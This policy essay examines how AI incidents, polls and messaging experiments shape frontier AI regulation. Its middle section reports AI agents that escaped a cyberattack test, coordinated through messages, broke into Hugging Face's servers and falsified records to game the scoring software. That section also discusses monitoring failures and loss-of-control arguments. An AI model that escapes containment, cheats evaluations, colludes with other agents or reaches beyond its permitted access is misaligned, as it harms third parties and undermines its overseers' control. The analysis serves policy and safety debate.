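*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares how harms from self-driving cars and deepfakes developed over time. It analyses 75 self-driving car incidents and 296 deepfake incidents from the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile mostly from news reports.

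In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber immediately suspended all its autonomous driving, and incidents across the industry returned to their earlier level within about a year. The researchers' measure of deepfake risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months, until their data ended. They attribute the difference to who controls the technology. A few companies with government permits run the self-driving fleets, while anonymous users have copied the deepfake software thousands of times, and nobody can recall it.

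The explanation is convincing, but its data are weak. California requires companies to report every collision involving a self-driving test car, so the researchers could check the news-based record against an official one. When they sorted each month into phases such as "rapid expansion", the two records matched 15.3% of the time, against 9.7% expected by chance. The quick recovery after crashes may therefore partly reflect a recovery in news coverage, although Uber's suspension is not in doubt.

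Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers estimated use of the tools from the "stars" that programmers give software on GitHub, and adjusted for publicity with Google search data. They tied the 2022 rise to two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023. Their six-phase scheme classed the period since 2022 as "mitigated", but they called it "unmitigated" on the grounds that nothing had been shown to reduce the risk. In an alternative version of their model, the risk was back near its average by 2025.

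The study covers every kind of deepfake, including financial fraud, and gives a minor fake the same weight as a huge theft. Its data end in September 2025, before the Grok scandal, the US takedown requirement and the EU ban. The study found no significant fall in risk after the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but almost none of the Act's requirements applied at that point.

The Grok case supports the researchers' explanation better than their statistics do. Grok produced sexual deepfakes, but one company ran it and could change it for every user at once, just as Uber could park its cars. The same distinction applies to frontier models, because a developer can withdraw a model only while it controls every copy. Once it loses that control, public outrage can't pressure anyone into withdrawing the model.

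### Which duties could apply to severe risks

| Law | Who has duties | Before release | After harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | People who publish images; platforms | None | Prosecution; removal within 48 hours |
| UK Online Safety Act | Platforms and search services | Assess the risk of illegal content before significant changes | Remove content; fines up to 10% of revenue |
| EU ban | Developers; users who set out to make the images | Adequate safeguards | Correct misuse; fines up to 7% of turnover |
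| SB 243 | Companion chatbot operators | Suicide-prevention protocol | Yearly referral counts; lawsuits |
| Product liability | Makers of defective products | None directly | Damages |

Unlike SB 53, none of these laws requires a developer to report a dangerous failure that hurt nobody. The yearly count under SB 243 would not identify particular incidents. Product liability gives developers a financial reason to test, and juries can apply it without a special AI law. But it requires an injured plaintiff and a company that can pay, so it would do little about a catastrophe whose damages exceeded the developer's assets.

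The EU ban offers the most useful template. A legislature could replace intimate images with help in making biological weapons and still bar companies from selling a system if the output is foreseeable and the safeguards are inadequate. Some of the technical work would also carry over, since refusal training and output filters can address both. But the ban explicitly lets companies develop the underlying capability and relies partly on correcting misuse once someone reports it. A model that can escape its developer's control may be dangerous before anyone sells it, and there may be no chance to correct the first failure.

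Outsiders usually find AI failures before the companies do. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from the same database and found that companies' own monitoring had detected only 24. In 57.5% of the cases, someone recalled, suspended or removed the system, mostly after harm and under outside pressure. The study searched reports for keywords and left out malicious misuse, so it excludes most deepfakes, and problems that companies fixed quietly would rarely reach the database. Even so, it describes the usual pattern for visible harm, in which a journalist or a parent discovers the damage and the company then responds. Rules for severe risks have to require developers to look for problems before harm occurs.

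## The AI agent intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models for a severe risk, the ability to carry out cyberattacks, when the models escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. People who feared losing control of AI had mostly argued from reasoning about future systems and from laboratory demonstrations, but after the intrusion they could also cite a specific, real incident.

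The break-in fits Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event better than the artists' losses do. It was sudden, did limited damage, and suggested that worse harm could follow. By December it had changed American politicians' proposals much more than American law.

### What the agents did

The models were working as agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI had told each agent to break into a piece of practice software, and most were supposed to work alone and without the internet. It ran them without many of the safeguards in its public products to see what they could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution.

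Agents stuck on such tasks exploited flaws in software that OpenAI's test systems shared. This gave them a route to the internet and a place to leave messages for one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

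The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Most already had the answers, but their written reasoning shows they expected the scoring software to check how they had found them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scoring. The software made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI admitted its part on July 21. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models at the end of the month. Meta and Google then made disclosures too. Another case involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's website during tests between May and August.

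### Before and after July 16

Dates cannot prove what caused a bill, but they can rule some causes out.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Binding? | Connection to the intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump's order on early government access to models | No | Came first |
| June 4 | House draft of the Great American AI Act | No | Came first |
| June 12 | Export controls halt access to two Anthropic models | Yes, until June 30 | Came first |
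| July 6 | Illinois enacts SB 315 | Yes, with audits from 2028 | Came first |
| **July 16** | **Hugging Face announces the breach** | | |
| July 23 | AI Kill Switch Act introduced | No, still in committee | Introduced two days after OpenAI's admission |
| August | OpenAI announces a training pause | No, the company's own choice | OpenAI cites the breach |
| September 11 | Reuters reports on a Senate draft | No | Insiders mainly credit a resignation |
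| September 12 | Amodei's essay on slowing down | No | Warns about groups of AI agents |
| September 25 | US–China channel announced | No rules for developers | Meant for AI incidents |
| September 29 | White House accord | No | Promises to stop models from hacking |
| September 30 | FTC official confirms a probe | An investigation only | Reportedly began before OpenAI's admission |
| October 4 | Trump creates the Super Intelligence Force | Advises the president | Its head cites the incidents |
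| By December 4 | Three stronger bills in Congress | No | Address risks the intrusions illustrated |

The most forceful American action in the table came before the breach. According to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, export controls cut off access to two of Anthropic's models on June 12, and Anthropic restored it on July 1. The Trump administration was therefore already willing to block access to a frontier model, whatever it thought of new laws.

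Illinois's audit law came ten days too early for the recent breaches by AI agents to have helped prompt it. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, nevertheless includes it in a wave of state laws that the breaches helped prompt.

### The companies pause

For two weeks, OpenAI stopped using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, to train the models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, and the run was still on hold when OpenAI published its account of the breach on August 26. Anthropic suspended some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a wider pause after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions.

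No laboratory paused in response to the 2023 pause letter. In 2026, two laboratories introduced partial pauses in response to an actual accident. No government ordered these pauses, and the companies could end them at any time. OpenAI cited the breach as a reason for tightening its controls, but it separately cited the abilities of Astra, the model it was about to release.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He feared that AI agents working together might seize the whole internet within a year, perhaps within six months, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Employees of AI companies also published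 an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which, like Amodei's text, is not binding.

### Washington's response

The Senate draft would give developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, names the negotiators as Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests.

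The breach may not have been the main reason for the draft. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that, according to people with knowledge of the talks, the senators were responding largely to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who feared AI would get out of control. If they were right, a theoretical argument moved the senators directly, though the drama of an insider quitting helped. The effects of the breach and the resignation are hard to separate, because the summer's break-ins probably made Coxon's warning more believable.

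Child protection competed with this work for lawmakers' time. Stan reports that Cruz cancelled a committee session scheduled before the August recess because he said he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. This is a small but direct sign that visible harm can delay work on severe risks, although Cruz was negotiating the catastrophic-risk bill by September.

In the one-page White House accord, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of protection: internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee both. The controls should prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, much like what happened in July. But the accord is voluntary, and the signatories agreed only that it may make sense "over time" to put these steps into law. Crowell & Moring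 compare it to the commitments that Biden obtained in 2023.

Trump's Super Intelligence Force has to turn the accord into something more definite. Its name comes from a September order instructing officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads the group, cited the visa applications to explain why it was considering a legal duty to report incidents. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said, according to MeriTalk. The group has 120 days from October 4, until about February 1, 2027, to advise Trump. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group's charter also covers the potential consequences of excessive regulation.

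The other two steps are weaker evidence that the intrusions moved policy. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, but Axios reported that the investigation had started before OpenAI admitted its part in the breach. The channel with China lets the two governments discuss AI incidents, and the negotiators probably had the summer's events in mind, but the channel does not require any company to test a model.

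### The bills of December

By December 4, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). They were Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from two House Democrats and a Republican. All three would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws.

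The MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, even though its June framework is officially voluntary. Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the administration's reviews are. In September a coalition asked the White House, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), to publish its framework so that Congress could draw on it.

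The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, as OpenAI's did against Hugging Face. Officials could also limit how fast a developer's models improved and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

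None of these bills has become law, and Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces". The Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, but the accord behind that deadline is still voluntary. The closest thing to enforcement over the intrusions so far is the European Commission's questioning of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Other reasons for the change

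AI models were getting better at hacking before any of them attacked Hugging Face. Britain's institute had reported a large jump in April, and Crowell & Moring think cybersecurity risks also prompted Trump's June order. Some testing and reporting proposals would therefore have moved forward in 2026 without the breach. The FRONTIER Act, for example, was introduced a week after Hugging Face's announcement but came from the draft published in June.

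The midterms changed what Congress might pass, and all three December bills came from Democrats, with one Republican co-author. But a new majority doesn't explain why they wrote about models escaping control when their voters were angrier about data centers. The intrusions had made the danger of models escaping control easier to describe to a committee. Lau and colleagues report that oversight of how AI companies disclose safety incidents is now on the Democrats' agenda.

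Other scandals also drew attention. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) links the growing sense of urgency in early December to hearings about Nvidia and the possible diversion of its chips to China. That dispute concerns export controls and national security, and it would have damaged trust in technology executives even if no agent had escaped a test.

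The companies had their own interests, and Anthropic's draft federal bill is the best example. Anthropic confirmed on October 16 that it was circulating the draft to lawmakers. The bill would require frontier developers to test their models, publish the results and submit to independent evaluation. But the government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. None of the summer's incidents came near those thresholds. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that companies could pay their own evaluators and that no other federal agency could halt a model.

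The draft would also override state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports. In June Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The two positions are consistent if the draft counts as strong. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, AFP reported. Calls to slow down could also benefit companies that are already ahead, and plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits alleging that the companies coordinated to "pace" AI development. But self-interest does not explain OpenAI's pause well, because OpenAI said the pause delayed its frontier research at significant cost.

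The breach probably caused the August pause and determined the timing of the Kill Switch Act. It also gave Clayton a concrete reason to consider mandatory incident reports. It probably also influenced the Senate draft and the December bills, though that effect is harder to measure. The FRONTIER Act would probably have been introduced anyway.

### The proposals were already written

Kingdon's claim that a proposal has to exist before the crisis fits this case well. Most of the ideas that politicians took up after July had appeared in a bill, a letter or a set of promises by 2025.

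| Idea in the 2026 steps | Earlier version |
|---|---|
| Power to block a dangerous model | SB 1047's ban on unsafe releases, 2024 |
| Ability to shut a model down | SB 1047, 2024 |
| Duty of care | SB 1047's "reasonable care", 2024 |
| Outside audits | The pause letter, 2023; SB 1047, 2024 |
| Voluntary testing, partly by outsiders | Promises to Biden, 2023 |
| Incident reports | SB 1047, 2024; SB 53, 2025 |
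| Limits on the pace of development | The pause letter, 2023 |

Broadly, the Kill Switch Act would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The first figure matches SB 1047's, and the second resembles the revenue threshold in SB 53. Business Today reported that Anthropic's draft also mirrors language in SB 53. People who had reasoned about future dangers thus supplied much of the content of these proposals, and the breach made politicians more willing to use it.

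The breach exposed a weakness in the older proposals, which treated testing as a safeguard and tended to treat misbehaviour during a test as a sign that the test was working. SB 53's rule on deceptive models, for instance, excludes tests designed to provoke deception. The Kill Switch Act covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems offered to third parties. The attack on Hugging Face started in a structured test and mainly involved an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore questions whether the bill would cover an incident like the one that prompted it. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to fixing this weakness because it would require tests before a company uses a model, even internally.

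### Bad security or a warning about control?

Many people read the incident as an ordinary security failure. OpenAI had told its models to hack, given some of them impossible tasks and connected the test systems to software with unknown flaws. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not understand what this activity meant. The company's usual monitors were not running on the test. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, emphasises these failures of monitoring and governance.

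On this reading, the remedy is to test models properly. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software setup from its public chatbot. It also calculated that its monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Nobody died, and the goal was a better test score. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

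This explains how the agents got out, but it does not fully explain why they attacked a third party. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack only inside the test, and their written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as out of bounds. Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents were active on the message board as the attack grew, and that over 90% of them quickly joined in. A few refused and called the activity unethical or malicious, so these models were able to stop. OpenAI blamed its safeguards and its models' behaviour, and said its training had rewarded similar cheating.

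The hundredfold improvement is also less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI measured it after the event, on the kind of failure it already knew about. A low rate of misbehaviour may not be enough if agents can recruit each other. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and a message board set up by one of them drew in more than a thousand others.

The evidence is limited. The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on July 7 to 13, so they did not examine the earlier warnings or check the company's claims about its monitoring. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, though they said they had noted any important removals. METR, where two of them work, has since called for deeper independent investigations into why agents misbehave, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause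 investigations*.

The extinction argument depends on several claims, and the breach supports only some of them. It shows capable systems pursuing a goal their makers didn't intend and getting past barriers meant to contain them. The agents' lack of malice doesn't weaken the argument, which doesn't require machines to hate anyone. But the agents did not prevent OpenAI from stopping them once it noticed. Many aimed to falsify the records of their own actions, and some succeeded on a small scale, but in every case the investigators saw, the purpose was to fool the scoring software, not people. The incident does not show that future systems will resist being switched off, or that they could kill everyone if they did.

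In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators still called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Whether that prediction is right depends on how fast models improve, which cannot be determined from the July records.

A legislator who blames the intrusions on bad security and one who fears extinction both have good reason to require safer test facilities, outside audits and prompt incident reports. They are more likely to disagree about the SAFE AI Act's power to limit how fast models improve, because if the problem was a badly run test, a developer can fix it without slowing development.

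## What polls and experiments show about public opinion

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters, taken between May 29 and June 3, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Of those surveyed, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but did not put it in their top two.

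Only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI among their top two issues. Rounding makes that figure uncertain, but most of the people who ranked AI highly were probably worried about something else. Senators therefore shouldn't assume that many of the 27% of voters who expect extinction will vote on it.

AI is also a low-salience issue outside the United States. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) describes a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including Britain, France and Germany. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet in various polls, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

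Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, expects opinion to move quickly once people see the effects of AI in their own lives. He compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended that right. Jain's expectation is a guess, and he says it is too soon to know the political consequences of AI.

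### The polls of autumn 2026

In an October poll, ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked respondents about several possible consequences of AI (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

| Possible consequence | Americans who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| AI eliminates many jobs | 65% |
| People lose the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
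| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humans go extinct | 33% |

Extinction came last of these, but a third of the country still saw a high risk of it, including 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans. Hacking came first, with majorities in both parties. Cyberattacks are also one of the severe risks that frontier AI laws address, so public worry doesn't divide neatly into harms people can see and dangers that only theorists discuss.

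In an AP-NORC poll published the same month, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About as many said the same about protecting workers. But people rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. "Human control" is also vague. It could mean having a way to shut down a dangerous model or having a person read loan applications.

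When pollsters make people choose which AI risk worries them more, people tend to pick economic harm. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, reports that voters lean towards economic disruption over AI falling out of human control.

People who worry about AI may still prefer to slow its development rather than stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 adults in which most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use AI to harm others. Respondents preferred to slow development, and very few wanted to stop it completely, partly because most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

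The AP-NORC poll suggests one reason these worries have had little effect at elections. Although 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, few people thought either party was better at dealing with it, so a voter who wants stricter rules has no obvious party to vote for. Even the anger over data centers in November was mostly about other concerns, such as the environment.

### Why these polls don't show a trend

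Comparing the polls in date order may not show the effect of the summer's intrusions. The earlier figures on the pace of AI come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and an Economist/YouGov poll reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

| Report | 2026 poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
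| Pew Research Center | February | AI is advancing "too quickly" | 63% |
| Tech Newsday | May | AI development is moving too fast | 71% |
| Fortune | October | AI is developing "too fast" | 64% |
| The Argument | May–June | Extinction is likely | 27% |
| The Pulse of NH | October | There is a high risk of extinction | 33% |

Differences in the polls' questions would explain the first three rows more simply than alarm rising in the spring and then falling after AI agents had attacked several organisations. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Among the rest, 75% thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, almost everyone chose "too fast", "too slow" or "about right".

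The two extinction figures are not directly comparable, though they suggest the opposite, that the intrusions frightened people. The earlier poll covered registered voters, and the later one covered all adults. The wording also matters, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten could reasonably call that a high risk without thinking extinction likely. To measure the effect of the intrusions, a pollster would have to ask similar samples the same question before and after July.

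Changes in public opinion are easier to track when a pollster repeats its own questions. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that the share of people who say AI makes them feel worried has fallen over three years, to around four in ten. This is only one pollster's measure of a general feeling, but it is a reason to doubt that the public is steadily becoming more alarmed.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

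Critics of the 2023 warnings, including the editors of *Nature*, argued that talk of extinction would distract people from harms AI was already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

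In each experiment, three groups read five news headlines with a few lines of accompanying text. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

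The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. This is a small shift, equivalent to about one person in four moving up one point. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31, but it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

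If the distraction claim were right, the same headlines should have lowered concern about immediate harms. They did not do so consistently.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change compared with no headlines | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability, 1–5 | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability, 1–5 | Third | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability, 1–10 | Third | +0.14 | No |
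| Likelihood, 1–10 | Second | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Impact, 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| Impact, 1–10 | Third | +0.11 | No |

Only one of the seven changes was negative. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction expected immediate harms to have a smaller impact. This is the only hint that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Every group in that experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

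This is good evidence against the simple claim that people who read about extinction stop worrying about biased software or lost jobs. But the participants came from an online panel, and the researchers balanced the samples only for ideology and gender. The participants also read five headlines once, which is different from following the news for years. Because the control group read nothing, some of the small increases may have come from reading about any danger of AI rather than the specific one in the headlines. Finally, people can rate one harm higher without rating another lower, but a legislature has limited time and may have to choose between them.

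Search data from outside the laboratory support the same conclusion, though less reliably. A 2023 analysis used Google data to estimate whether interest in existential risk reduced interest in other AI topics, controlling for general interest in AI. It found no clear effect on most of those topics. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, but also with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright.

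The copyright result is the closest thing to evidence that the extinction warnings drew attention away from artists. But searches about copyright were well above their earlier level after the warnings of spring 2023, so the warnings could at most have slowed their growth. The estimates also depend on the assumption that nothing unmeasured affected interest in both subjects. The analyst acknowledged that this assumption was probably false and called the evidence weak.

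### Distraction inside governments and companies

Many critics are more worried about institutions than about the public. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break this argument into four claims about what talk of extinction does:

1. It increases hype and investment.
2. It helps technology executives dominate policy discussions and argue for self-regulation.
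3. It lets companies steer public debate towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

Swoboda and colleagues think all four claims are poorly supported. They argue that ChatGPT explains the surge of investment better than the warnings do, and that executives were already powerful. They found little evidence that companies consistently talk about the future to avoid discussing present problems. Google's chief executive, for example, called biased output from the company's image generator unacceptable, and Google took the feature offline for more testing. Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are possible. For instance, a rule that makes developers remove biased material from training data might do nothing about loss of control. Risto Uuk, a coauthor, works for the Future of Life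 Institute, which published the pause letter.

Their answer about executives is the least convincing. Executives who were already powerful could still have gained from the warnings, and several of them met Sunak and Biden in May 2023. But their companies still faced compulsory reporting under Biden's order.

Britain's AI Security Institute is a better example for the critics. In 2025 it stopped working on bias but kept working on loss of control. The government was giving the institute a stronger focus on security at the time, so the extinction argument may not have been the reason. Senator Cruz made the opposite choice when he cancelled a committee session on frontier AI to concentrate on child safety. Institutions do have to choose between subjects, and surveys of the public can't measure those choices, but there is no clear evidence that institutions usually put severe risks first.

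### The Seismic Foundation's message test

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which AI risks would persuade people to act. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press governments to reduce AI risks. In October 2025 they showed 18 short messages to 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

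The researchers used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages from the set of 18. For each question, the person picked the most and least compelling message. Each person saw each message about 3.3 times on average. The researchers then combined the choices into a score for each message and averaged the scores by theme.

Jobs came first, followed by children, and existential risk came last. The messages about children were the most consistent, and all three did well. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The description in the paper's abstract of existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" is therefore slightly overstated.

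The test shows which of the 18 messages people preferred to the others, but a theme's rank doesn't show whether its messages would move anyone to act. The researchers did not include a comparison group that saw no message, and they did not check whether anyone later signed a petition or contacted a politician.

The ranking also doesn't measure support for AI safety policy. Someone who finds a message about jobs compelling may want retraining, higher unemployment benefits or a ban on automation, none of which would make a frontier model safer. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared about jobs but seldom saw political action as a response to the threat to their own work, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

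Severe risks sometimes beat present harms. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and ranked above both inequality and mental health. The mental health result was less reliable, because one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the theme's average. SB 1047 and SB 53 both dealt with weapons of mass destruction, so a campaign for a frontier AI law could talk about them instead of extinction.

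### From public anger to safety rules

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should start with harms people already care about and then link them to wider reforms. Anger over suicides linked to chatbots, for example, could lead to testing before release, independent audits, liability for harm and whistleblower protection. They compare this with environmental politics, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became one lasting policy agenda.

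The authors openly favour this kind of mobilisation, and they describe their comparison as a guide to thinking, not a prediction. They also warn that campaigns could stall at shallow measures such as age restrictions or parental controls. California's chatbot law, SB 243, is an example, since it does little to build the capacity to oversee frontier models. The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes goes further by setting a condition on release.

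Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation for the weakness of extinction messages is more speculative. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike any they have experienced. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence about AI, though psychologists have documented all three tendencies in other areas.

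### What people searched for

The same paper uses Google search data from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, but stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI suicide" rose after three deaths received news coverage, in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025. The last rise, after the Raine family sued OpenAI, was by far the largest. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been near zero, rose at the same time.

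The search data are reasonable evidence that a teenager's death made more people curious about regulation than the extinction statement had, but weak evidence about political pressure. People may search for a phrase because they saw it in a headline, and someone who worries about losing control of AI might never type "AI extinction". The paper describes search data as an illustrative but limited measure of salience.

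Searches are an even poorer guide to what governments do. The Bletchley Park summit had little effect on searches for "AI extinction", but Sunak launched Britain's safety institute there. In California, Scott Wiener added rules for frontier developers to SB 53 in July 2025, a month before searches for "AI regulation" rose sharply. In both cases officials acted on severe risks while few people were searching for them.

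### Extinction messages can still change minds

A study of 1,200 Americans compared fearful, hopeful and mixed appeals about existential risk from AI with no message, a comparison Seismic's ranking can't make. Fearful appeals raised people's estimates of the risk the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. All the appeals increased support for regulation, but hopeful ones increased it the most, partly because they made people think regulation could work.

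These results suggest that extinction messages can increase support for policy even if people find other messages more compelling. They also cast doubt on the idea that people simply shut out reminders of death. An advocate who frightens people without offering a remedy may persuade them that the danger is real but not that a law would help. However, the study measured attitudes, which people may not act on.

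A longer argument can also have an effect, at least on people who come to hear it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. Soares, who runs a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised objections in a longer conversation, and the audience asked questions.

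Eighty-nine people answered both surveys, which asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose by only about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 people did not change their answer. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which overstates the change. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the argument before changed their estimates the most, with nine raising them and none lowering them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

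The event is weak evidence about the general public because the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The study also had no comparison group, the speaker co-wrote it, and some attendees may have felt expected to sound more worried afterwards. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of voters agreed with the same statement about extinction, so it may be harder to get people to rank the risk highly than to persuade them that it matters.

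### Warnings about jobs and bias

In March 2024, political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether an urgent warning about jobs would increase demand for government action among 2,440 American adults. Participants read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers such as software engineers, teachers and nurses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group got no date.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that telling people AI would threaten jobs sooner barely changed their support for responses such as retraining and a universal basic income. The university's account is inconsistent about worry. It says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but also that only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about losing jobs. The experiment did not ask about testing frontier models, so it can't show whether fear for jobs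 would help a safety law, but it does show that a subject people care about won't necessarily change their views on policy.

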